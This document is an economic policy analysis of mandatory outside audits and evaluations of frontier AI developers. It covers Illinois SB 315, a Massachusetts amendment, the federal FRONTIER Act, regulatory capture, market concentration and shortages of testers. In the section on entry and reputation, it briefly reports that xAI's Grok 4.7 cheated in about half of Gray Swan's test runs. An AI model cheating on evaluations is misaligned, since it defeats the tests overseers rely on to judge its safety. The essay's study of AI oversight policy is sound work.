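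Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. In the Senate's version, state officials, like the public, are entitled only to the redacted report.

The law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform there, and the law does not require anyone to repeat a sample of the audits. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

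A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest firm covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity would probably worry most developers more than the fine.

### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts may go further. The committee version of the state Senate's economic development bill only set up a commission to consider requiring outside audits, according to the Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Senator Rush's amendment, published as *Senate No. 3224* (2026), contains a mandate with two separate checks.

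One is a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The other is an independent evaluation of the developer's models at least every 120 days. The evaluator must assess each type of catastrophic risk, judge how far the models can automate AI research, and report whether it disagrees with the developer's published risk report. The developer must answer relevant questions and give the evaluator access to its most capable models. The developer's risk report must also cover models it uses only internally, if they are much more capable than its released models.

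This is closer to a third-party test than the Illinois audit is, but the amendment does not explicitly require evaluators to run their own tests. They could rely largely on the developer's evidence, as METR mostly did in its reviews of Anthropic.

The amendment would give evaluators more independence than most have had. An evaluator would publish its own report, and the developer could redact it only on grounds listed in the law. The state's attorney general would set standards for evaluators, could rate them on their rigour and track record, and would try to arrange government or pooled funding. Until that funding existed, developers would pay evaluators at market rates. Pooled funding and published ratings would bring the system closer to the one that reduced false reports in Gujarat.

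METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic cost roughly $250,000, as estimated earlier. At that rate, three evaluations a year would cost a developer about $750,000, which is 0.15% of annual revenue for a firm that brings in $500 million. This excludes the cost of the compliance audit and employees' time.

Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that Massachusetts could not use the findings to halt AI development. Users would therefore benefit only if the published reports led developers to fix problems, or led customers, insurers or other governments to pressure the developers.

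The proposal may not become law. The House passed its version of the economic development bill 148–2 without any rules for frontier AI (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a joint version since July 30 but had not agreed on one by December 3. The bill expires if they fail to finish by January 5, 2027. Legislators also have about a dozen other bills to finish, and the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubted in November that they would complete them all (Lisinski, *Lower your expectations*, 2026). Even if the bill passes, the governor can veto individual sections (MAPC, *Senate Economic Development Bond Bill Summary*, 2026).

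### The FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that they introduced it on July 23, 2026, and that it went to two House committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places developers in three tiers, each of which adds duties to those of the tier below:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
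- **Large frontier developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. They must also hire a licensed independent verification organisation.

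The verification organisation has a harder job than the auditor, because it must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no accepted method for comparing the two, so the bill has each organisation propose its own methods when it applies for a licence. A new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would decide whether the methods were adequate. Methods could then improve without a new law, but developers, who choose which organisation to hire, might pick the most lenient one.

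The bill has some protection against this. The verification organisation must report at least every six months and send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hide a bad result from the government. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to check the findings, and can revoke the licence of an organisation that approves inadequate safeguards. If a verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. An outside check could therefore lead to a product being taken off the market, which is not possible under the Massachusetts proposal.

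Verification organisations would be largely immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct. Immunity might attract more organisations to the work, but it weakens one incentive to assess models carefully.

The sponsors seem to have worried that there would be too few testers. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verification organisations had licences, how independent they were, whether they could meet demand and what kept others from entering the field. Developers would not need an assessment until a year after the first organisation with room for a client received its licence. But that year would begin for every very large developer even if the organisation was small.

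| Rule | Firms covered | What the outsider judges | Minimum frequency | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance with the law and the firm's framework | Yearly, from 2028 | Law |
| Massachusetts audit | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the law | Yearly | Under negotiation |
| Massachusetts evaluation | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk from the models | Every 120 days | Under negotiation |
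| FRONTIER Act audit | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of $1 billion over three years | Compliance with the firm's framework | Yearly | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act verification | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of $10 billion over three years | Whether safeguards are adequate | Every six months | Introduced |

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI as targets. The Massachusetts provision would fall in the same area. State laws that protect children would survive, so California could probably keep the chatbot audits in SB 1119.

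The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect AI policy to get more attention, though they think states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### California, New York and the European Union

Other frontier AI laws mostly rely on developers to check themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act in its definitions and thresholds. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that developers assess and disclose their own risks under the California and New York laws. California requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but does not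 require them to use any.

The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of products. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, let most providers certify their own compliance. An outside body must check some biometric systems, and AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the outside checks those products already need. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for serious risks but may do much of this work themselves. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

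### Who supports and opposes the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of the Illinois bill. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. OpenAI said such a standard would let smaller companies thrive. The state Senate passed the bill 52–5.

The main objection to the audits came from the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, called them an "expensive requirement" for startups with few lawyers or none. This is hard to reconcile with the bill, which requires audits only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, enough to afford lawyers. A startup controlled by a much larger company could be an exception, because the threshold counts the revenue of both. Smaller frontier developers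 must still publish reports on their models and disclose serious incidents, so they have some legal costs, but they don't have to pay for an audit.

Other critics found the bill too weak. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that transparency, testing and auditing should be "foundational safeguards" rather than the most that companies have to do.

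Agreement between the developers broke down over a Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic called "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", as Ryan reports. OpenAI wanted other states to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy work, said that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* puts Google on OpenAI's side.

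OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people from the dangers legislators feared. The amendment does not make a developer wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would be indirect. Engineers might spend time answering evaluators' questions, or a developer might hold back a model to avoid a critical report. Such delays would probably be much shorter than if the state had to approve each release.

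Verification organisations could gain from a mandate too. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act and argued for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" instead of a single testing method fixed in law. Such a market might well produce better tests, and it would also give testers customers who were legally required to buy their services.

### How a rule can hurt rivals more than its supporters

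In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means steering regulation to its own advantage. He also blamed the company for state rules that he said were damaging startups. Sacks made the charge before Illinois legislators proposed their audits, but critics could make it against any rule that large developers support.

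The economic version of the argument is the theory of raising rivals' costs, which Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out in a 1983 article. When a company's competitors face higher costs, they charge more or sell less, so the company can raise its own price or win some of their customers. It gains if the extra revenue exceeds its own extra cost. Unlike a price war, this strategy does not require the company to lose money first.

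Suppose a rule requires a safeguard that costs most developers $3 per customer. The market leader already has most of the safeguard, so it pays only another 50 cents per customer. If the market price rises by $2, the leader makes $1.50 more from each customer. With 10 million customers, it gains $15 million, less the profit lost from any who leave because of the higher price.

An annual audit is a fixed cost, which gives competitors little reason to raise their prices, so the leader gains mainly if a competitor closes or decides not to enter. If a $750,000 audit causes a rival that earns $500,000 a year to close, the leader gains if it makes more than $750,000 from the rival's former customers. If every firm that has to pay for an audit can afford it, none closes and the leader loses $750,000.

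The charge that mandatory testing hurts small firms is therefore much weaker when a law exempts them. The toy and drug rules that hurt small companies did so largely because those companies had to pay for testing. Illinois exempts the developers that an audit would be most likely to drive out, which gives them a slight cost advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. The threshold is also unlikely to discourage a developer from growing. By the 1% standard that the Consumer Product Safety Commission's staff use, a cost would have to exceed $5 million to be significant for the smallest developer covered.

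Exempt firms could still lose in other ways. If hospitals and banks came to expect an audit report from every AI supplier, a small developer would have to buy an audit or lose those customers. Legislators could also lower the threshold later, once large developers had helped establish the principle of mandatory testing. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them.

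An exemption that looks generous can also leave out firms that most people would consider small. Suppose a startup has trained a frontier model, has annual revenue of $30 million and has spent $2 billion of its investors' money on AI over three years. Illinois would exempt the startup from the audit, but the FRONTIER Act would not, because the startup's three-year revenue of $90 million and its spending both exceed the Act's thresholds for a large frontier developer. The burden on new entrants therefore depends heavily on whether a law measures a firm's size by revenue, spending or computing power.

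Large developers might instead want to burden each other. Even if an evaluation's fee were the same for all of them, it could hurt a developer with weak safeguards much more, because that developer would have to fix them or endure a critical public report. Anthropic may expect to do well in such an evaluation. When Anthropic backed the Massachusetts proposal in August, METR had already reviewed one of the company's risk reports, while OpenAI was only then trying out embedded evaluators. The new duties would therefore have changed Anthropic's practices less than OpenAI's.

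### What a company's support reveals

A company may support a testing law for reasons that have little to do with its rivals' costs. It may fear that someone else's accident will turn customers against all AI, as the toy recalls hurt makers whose toys were safe. It may want one national standard instead of conflicting state laws. Its leaders may believe the risk is real and voluntary measures are not enough. A careful developer could also want a mandate to stop laxer competitors from undercutting it, a problem Dario Amodei has complained about.

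These motives lead to different predictions about which rules a company will favour.

| Motive | Should the rule cover small developers? | Should the public pay for the tests? | Are stricter state rules welcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising small rivals' costs | Yes | No | Yes, if rivals must pay |
| Fear of others' accidents | Yes, if they could cause a scandal | Yes | Yes, if they prevent accidents |
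| One national standard | No strong view | No strong view | No |
| Belief that the risk is real | Yes, if their models are dangerous | Yes | Yes, if they reduce the risk |

A company that demands testing for small developers may sincerely fear an accident or may want to hurt its rivals, so its position on who pays is more revealing. If the government paid for every test, careful firms would still be protected from their competitors' accidents, but the fee could no longer drive a small rival out. Lobbying over Massachusetts's plan for pooled funding could therefore help reveal companies' motives. A company that backed the evaluations but lobbied against public money for small developers' tests would look much more like one trying to raise rivals' costs.

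OpenAI's record is fairly consistent with wanting a national standard. It backed the Illinois law and objected when Massachusetts proposed something different. But the Illinois law also differed from the California and New York laws, because it added audits, and OpenAI still supported it. OpenAI may therefore have been willing to accept differences between states as long as the checks were light.

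A company can also support a mild rule to head off a harsher one. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that OpenAI had earlier backed another Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI developers from liability for catastrophic harm. Chris Lehane, who speaks for OpenAI on policy, later said the company's blanket support was an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield. If a company expected audits to replace liability, it could gain from them without harming any rival. The Illinois law doesn't provide that benefit directly, since it leaves duties under other laws in place.

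Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations is harder to explain as an attempt to hurt startups, since the proposal covers only large developers. Anthropic would also give up some control, because it could have vetoed METR's October review but could not veto a report under the Massachusetts rules. Its willingness to accept this is some evidence that it takes the risk seriously, but a company that expected its larger competitors to do worse in the same evaluations would also be likely to accept it.

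The amendments that companies request in private, particularly any that change who is covered or who pays, could help separate these explanations and would be more informative than press statements. Evidence of whether companies' positions change with their costs would also help. If OpenAI objected to the Massachusetts proposal mainly because of the burden of outside evaluation, its objection should have weakened since it accepted embedded assessors in November. If it mainly wanted uniform rules, it should still object to the state proposal but be more open to similar evaluations under federal law.

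A study of share prices could show what investors expect from a testing law. If share prices rose for the companies that supported the law and fell for their smaller competitors when it passed, investors probably expected it to weaken competition. If all of them rose, investors may have expected fewer scandals. Such a study would work only for publicly traded developers, and overlapping news would complicate it, as it did the recall studies.

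Companies and investors can also misjudge a rule's effects, as investors in the largest drug makers may have done in 1962. A developer could end up profiting from a testing mandate it opposes today. Another might support a mandate to hurt its rivals, only for them to pass the tests easily.

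## How concentration in frontier AI changes who gains

Much of the evidence on testing and recalls comes from industries with many sellers. Only a few developers train the most capable AI models, and this changes how a testing mandate would affect prices, new entrants and the testers.

### How concentrated the market is

ChatGPT leads among consumers, but the size of its lead depends on whether the estimate includes phone apps. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports estimates of web browser visits in September. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) describes a study by the marketing agency Graphite that also counted apps and covered July to September.

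| Assistant | Share of browser visits | Share of browser and app visits |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Grok (xAI) | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.5% | Not listed |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Both measures probably understate Google's reach, because its AI answers also appear in 62% of American searches.

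Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of sellers' percentage shares. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The browser figures give a total of about 3,900, down from about 5,400 in October 2025. The figures that include apps give about 6,700.

Anthropic leads among businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which uses data from a company that handles business payments, found that 43.8% of US businesses paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that only 4% paid xAI in July. A business can pay several developers, so these figures are not market shares.

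Anthropic also leads in revenue. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* reports that Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion. The true gap may be smaller. Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* explains that Anthropic counts the full value of some sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales.

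In an earlier survey of 100 executives at large companies, OpenAI was well ahead, with about 56% of the companies' spending on AI models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes that Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm behind the survey, is an investor in OpenAI. The survey still found that the market was consolidating around a few dominant suppliers. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* also suggests consolidation, although its figure covers only startups and so leaves out Google.

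The best open-weight models trail the leading closed models by some months, and by Ramp's count only 3.6% of businesses use them. The true figure is probably lower, because Ramp counts customers of platforms that also sell access to closed models. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found no visible loss of OpenAI or Anthropic customers to cheaper Chinese models, but found that many businesses were sensitive to cost.

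### Why prices can fall with so few sellers

Businesses in Ramp's data paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens (the word fragments that AI models process) in March 2026 and $0.68 about six months later, a fall of 41%. OpenAI and Anthropic had both cut prices, and some businesses had also made cheaper models their default. Suppose a million tokens cost $1.00 on a frontier model and $0.40 on a standard one. If the frontier model's share of use falls from 53% to 45%, the average price falls by 7% without any price cut.

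Two sellers are enough for a price war if customers can switch easily. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* observed that OpenAI's coding agent did the same tasks as Anthropic's for less money and that switching between them cost very little.

Few developers take part in the price war because training is so expensive. Suppose it costs each developer $4 billion a year. Before paying for training, each earns $10 billion a year if there are two developers, $4.5 billion if there are three, and $2.5 billion if there are four. With four developers, each would lose $1.5 billion a year, so only three stay in the market, however hard they compete.

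Falling prices do not prove that competition is strong, because costs may be falling faster. If the cost of serving a million tokens had fallen from $0.60 in March to $0.20 six months later, the seller's margin would have risen from 48% to 71% of the price, even though the price fell. However, in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*, the fund manager Dan Niles says that price competition between the two leading developers is increasing and their operating margins are falling.

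### Published results when there are few rivals

Disclosure theory has conflicting implications for markets like this. In *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) compare two competing firms with a cartel that sells the same two products. In their model, buyers differ in taste, and each product's quality is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Each competing firm knows only its own product's quality, while the cartel knows both. Proving quality costs money, and firms decide whether to pay for proof before they set prices.

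Suppose proof raises buyers' estimate of one product's quality by 0.3. The model then gives these changes:

| | Price of the proven product | Its share of buyers | Price of the other product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Competing firms | +0.10 | +5 points | −0.10 |
| Cartel | +0.225 | +7.5 points | +0.075 |

When one firm proves that its product is safe, its competitor cuts its own price, which reduces the first firm's gain. A cartel instead raises the prices of both products, so it gains more from each disclosure and pays for proof more often.

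Buyers can still be better off with competition than with a cartel. If the products are worth 2 to buyers before any adjustment for quality and taste, and nobody discloses anything, competing firms charge 1 and the cartel charges 2. Average consumer surplus is then 1.25 with competition and 0.25 with the cartel.

The difference in disclosure also depends on the cost of proof. When proof costs 20% of a firm's typical revenue, a competing firm pays for it if its quality is above 0.61, while the cartel pays to prove its better product if that product's quality is above 0.38. At 4% of revenue, the cut-offs are 0.14 and 0.08. A $2 million audit costs a firm with $5 billion in revenue only 0.04% of that revenue. At that level both cut-offs are below 0.002, so nearly every firm would volunteer to be audited.

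The cost of the test is therefore a poor explanation for why a frontier developer doesn't publish safety test results. Secrecy may be a better one, since publishing results can reveal how a product works. The developer may also lack a test that buyers trust, or fear a price war, as in Board's model.

In Levin and colleagues' model, forcing firms to disclose more always raises consumer surplus. But firms already disclose more than is best for buyers and sellers together, partly because a firm that proves its quality ignores how much worse this makes silent firms look. When proof costs 4% of revenue, total surplus would be highest if competing firms paid for it only when their quality was above 0.76.

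Neither Levin and colleagues' model nor Board's exactly fits a market with three or four frontier developers. Levin and colleagues say that extending theirs beyond two firms is not straightforward. Board assumes that firms know each other's quality, which suits public chatbots. Levin and colleagues assume that they don't, which is a better fit for internal safeguards and unreleased models.

Who gains also depends on the type of customer. Business customers that can switch easily may set off a price war between developers once a test shows that two models are equally good. Many consumers pay nothing, so a published result cannot lower their price, but they could gain through fewer advertisements, higher usage limits or a better product.

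The number of developers also affects what a test is likely to reveal. Suppose each developer independently has a 50% chance of having an excellent model, and a test shows which ones do.

| Number of developers | Exactly one is excellent | Two or more are excellent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 38% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 69% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

If testing shows that only one developer is excellent, that developer can charge more, whereas two or more excellent developers have to compete. With ten developers, the published results almost always show buyers several good options, but with three, there is a substantial chance that publication strengthens one developer's position. Buyers would still learn which model was best, but they might pay more for it.

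Frontier developers can also gain when the tests cover their customers' products instead of their own. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider that serves two competing downstream firms. In this model, policies that increase quality competition between those firms always help consumers. They also raise the provider's profit and reduce the downstream firms' profits. A published comparison of school chatbots could have this effect, because the sellers would spend more on adapting the underlying model. But if several model providers competed for that business, each might keep less of the gain.

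### Entry and the established firm's reputation

An entrant may have an advantage because an established developer has a reputation to protect. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies this idea using linear regression, a simple statistical method, as a stand-in for training a language model.

Each company chooses how much of its training data to label with the best-performing answers and how much with the safest ones. More safety training makes the model perform worse. The established company has to meet a stricter safety standard, because regulators watch large developers more closely and its many users expose faults sooner. Users choose whichever model performs better. The question is how much data the entrant needs to match the established company.

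The main result appears in a simplified version where a model's performance shortfall is *s*² + *N*^(−0.34). Here *s* is the share of training devoted to safety and *N* is the amount of data. The exponent is an estimate for language models that Jagadeesan and colleagues also use. Suppose the established company has unlimited data and devotes 20% of training to safety. Its shortfall is then 0.04.

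| Entrant's share of training devoted to safety | Data it needs to match the established company |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 13,000 units |
| 10% | 30,000 units |
| 15% | 147,000 units |
| 19% | 12 million units |
| 20% | No amount is enough |

The entrant can match a company with unlimited data only because it spends less on safety. As the two companies' safety standards converge, the amount of data the entrant needs grows without limit. In the full model, another source of error makes this growth steeper.

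A uniform mandate that made both companies devote either 20% or 25% of training to safety would remove the entrant's advantage entirely. A uniform minimum of 10% would remove only part of it, because the established company would keep a higher standard to protect its reputation. The entrant would then need 30,000 units instead of 13,000. If the established company had limited data, an entrant under the same standard would need just as much data.

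Exempting small firms from testing preserves their advantage by letting them sell products that are less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that stricter scrutiny of dominant companies can encourage new firms to enter the market, but warn of a race to the bottom on safety. Users get more choice, but they and bystanders bear more risk.

Some mandates don't close the gap, because an entrant could pass an audit like the one in Illinois with a less demanding framework than its rivals have. A published third-party test might do more to close it, by exposing a small developer's faults before the developer has enough users to find them.

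The model assumes that users don't care about safety for its own sake. But a hospital might refuse to buy from an unknown developer without proof of safety, so a test could help that developer enter. The model also leaves out prices and whether an entrant survives after matching its rival. Weak safeguards have not been enough to win a large share so far. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs, yet only 4% of businesses were xAI customers in July.

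### Who can afford a $2 million audit

Suppose an audit costs $2 million a year, whatever the size of the firm.

| Annual revenue | Audit as a share of revenue |
|---:|---:|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $5 billion | 0.04% |
| $68 billion | 0.003% |

The last row is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $2 million about every 15 minutes. A homework chatbot company with $10 million in revenue could lose its entire profit to a $2 million fee.

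Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, argues that training costs, not testing costs, keep the number of frontier developers small. Wilson, then at the Center for AI Policy, which favoured mandatory testing, estimated that a good set of tests before release would cost $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini. Even if testing cost ten times that much, it would be a small part of the cost of entering the frontier market.

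Comparing the $2 million fee with training costs makes sense for a startup that has raised $1 billion and earned almost nothing, since the fee is only 0.2% of its funds, but it makes less sense for a downstream firm that trains no model. Wilson's estimate also leaves out the cost of any delay and of fixing the problems the tests find.

A revenue threshold protects small firms but gives those just below it a reason to stop growing. Suppose the threshold is $500 million and a developer keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar in revenue as profit. Growing from $499 million to $501 million adds $600,000 in profit but triggers an audit that costs $2 million. The developer is better off staying just below the threshold unless it can reach about $507 million in revenue.

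A developer whose revenue doubles every year would cross that range, from $500 million to $507 million, in about a week. If the threshold were $10 million, it would have to reach nearly $17 million to recover the fee, which would take about nine months. A low threshold can therefore discourage growth much more than a high one, even though the audit costs the same. A fee that rose gradually with revenue would avoid the problem.

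Open-weight models may have no single seller to charge. One organisation trains the model, but many companies can run it for customers, and some modify it. The original developer may be abroad or earn little from the model.

Suppose 20 companies sell access to the same open-weight model. If each had to buy its own $2 million test, they would spend $40 million testing identical copies. A shared test would cost each company $100,000. But without a rule for sharing the cost, each would prefer to let another pay, even if they all needed the result. A regulator could pay for one test of the original model and require further tests only from companies that changed the model or removed its safeguards.

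Driving these companies out of the market could hurt even users who have never used an open-weight model, because a closed developer has less freedom to raise prices when its customers can switch to a cheaper alternative. Open-weight models may therefore have a larger effect on prices than their use by 3.6% of businesses would suggest.

### Shared reputation and joint standards

Freedman and colleagues argued that toy makers spent too little on safety because much of the harm from a scandal fell on their competitors. That problem should be smaller in a concentrated industry. Suppose one AI developer could prevent a scandal by spending $1.5 billion on a safeguard, and the scandal would cost the industry $10 billion, split among developers in proportion to their size. If the industry had ten equal developers, that developer would lose $1 billion in the scandal and would not pay for the safeguard,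 but if it had four, the developer would lose $2.5 billion and would pay.

Small developers would still have too little reason to act, because one with 4% of the market would bear only $400 million of the loss. A mandate would therefore protect the industry's reputation most by binding small or careless frontier developers, but a revenue threshold may exempt them.

Concentration may weaken another motive for safety. In Tsoy's model, firms with fewer competitors gain less by using safety to win each other's customers.

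Anthropic has told investors that other developers' failures could hurt it. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in the company's stock-market filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. Anthropic also says in the filing that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not an estimate of how likely or large the damage would be. But it shows that Anthropic sees a commercial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

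How much a developer has to fear from a rival's failure depends on how many users the rival has. Suppose the browser shares match shares of users, and a scandal drives away 10% of an assistant's users, half of whom move to competitors. If the assistant is ChatGPT, its competitors gain users overall unless more than 6.5% of their own users give up AI assistants. If it is Claude, its competitors lose users overall once just over 0.5% of their own users give up AI assistants. ChatGPT's smaller rivals could therefore gain users from its failure, while OpenAI has more reason to worry about a failure at one of them.

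A small number of developers can agree on common safety standards more easily than thousands of toy makers could, but they can also agree more easily to keep prices high. Suppose four developers share a market equally at a high price, and one of them could take the whole market for three months by breaking the agreement, after which a price war would end everyone's profits. Breaking the agreement would earn that developer an extra three times its usual quarterly profit, so it keeps the agreement if it values its future profits at more than that. With 20 developers, it would have to value its future profits at more than 19 times its usual quarterly profit, so the agreement is much harder to sustain.

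Recent price cuts suggest that frontier developers are not colluding to keep prices high. But regular meetings about safety could give them a chance to discuss release dates, prices or computing budgets. An auditor who works for several developers could also pass such information between them. A law that set the standard publicly and barred testers from sharing developers' commercial plans would provide the benefits of a common standard with less risk of collusion.

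### The shortage of testers

The market for testing frontier models is also small, which affects both the independence and the speed of testing. Suppose a testing organisation has four clients that each pay $2 million a year, and its staff and equipment cost $7 million, leaving a profit of $1 million. If one client leaves after a harsh report, the tester runs a loss of $1 million a year. With 40 clients paying $200,000 each, it could lose one and still make $800,000. A tester that depends on a few developers therefore takes a greater financial risk when it reports honestly on any of them.

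More testers would make developers less dependent on any one of them, but could also make it easier for developers to choose a lenient one. Amuse on X, a conservative opinion newsletter, acknowledges this risk, although its main concern is that too few testers will qualify. It compares the FRONTIER Act's licensed verification organisations with a bridge inspection system in which only three firms are allowed to inspect, every appointment takes nine months, and rejected engineers never learn why.

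Queues can become long before testers are fully booked. In the simplest mathematical model, one tester serves clients who arrive at random, and the length of each job also varies at random. If an average evaluation takes 11 weeks, as METR's did at Anthropic, the average wait is:

| Share of time the tester is busy | Average wait |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 11 weeks |
| 80% | 44 weeks |
| 95% | 4 years |

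Developers would wait less if several testers shared one queue, and regular appointments would help too. But requests may arrive together if developers release models at about the same time.

Waiting for a safety test can cost a new developer far more than the test itself. A startup that spends $20 million a month would use up $180 million during a nine-month wait, 90 times the price of a $2 million audit. It could also miss the best time to sell its model: one ready in March 2026 but delayed six months would have entered a market where the average price of tokens was 41% lower. Established developers would keep selling their existing models during the wait.

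A queue has this effect only if a developer cannot sell without a result, and under the Massachusetts proposal it can. The 12-engineer lab in the newsletter's example would also be too small to need one of the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations. It could still face delays if the same organisations carried out other audits, or if large customers refused to buy an unverified model.

The FRONTIER Act's yearly review of the tester market could reveal a shortage, but the newsletter argues that the review would come too late. It calls for new testing capacity to be in place before testing becomes mandatory. It also proposes that testers publish their waiting times, give written reasons for rejecting a developer, and undergo periodic performance checks. Licensing standards should admit qualified testers with different technical methods.

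Its proposal to let developers carry valid evidence from one tester to another would make it easier to leave a slow or expensive tester. A developer could also leave a strict tester for a lenient one without starting again. Requiring that the new tester receive all of the old tester's findings, including the unfavourable ones, would reduce that risk.

Pooled funding would address testers' dependence on their clients more directly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August. A levy of 0.04% on that revenue would raise $42 million a year, enough for 21 audits at $2 million each. The law would have to set the levy and give control of the money to someone other than the two companies. Otherwise they could threaten to cut every tester's funding at once.
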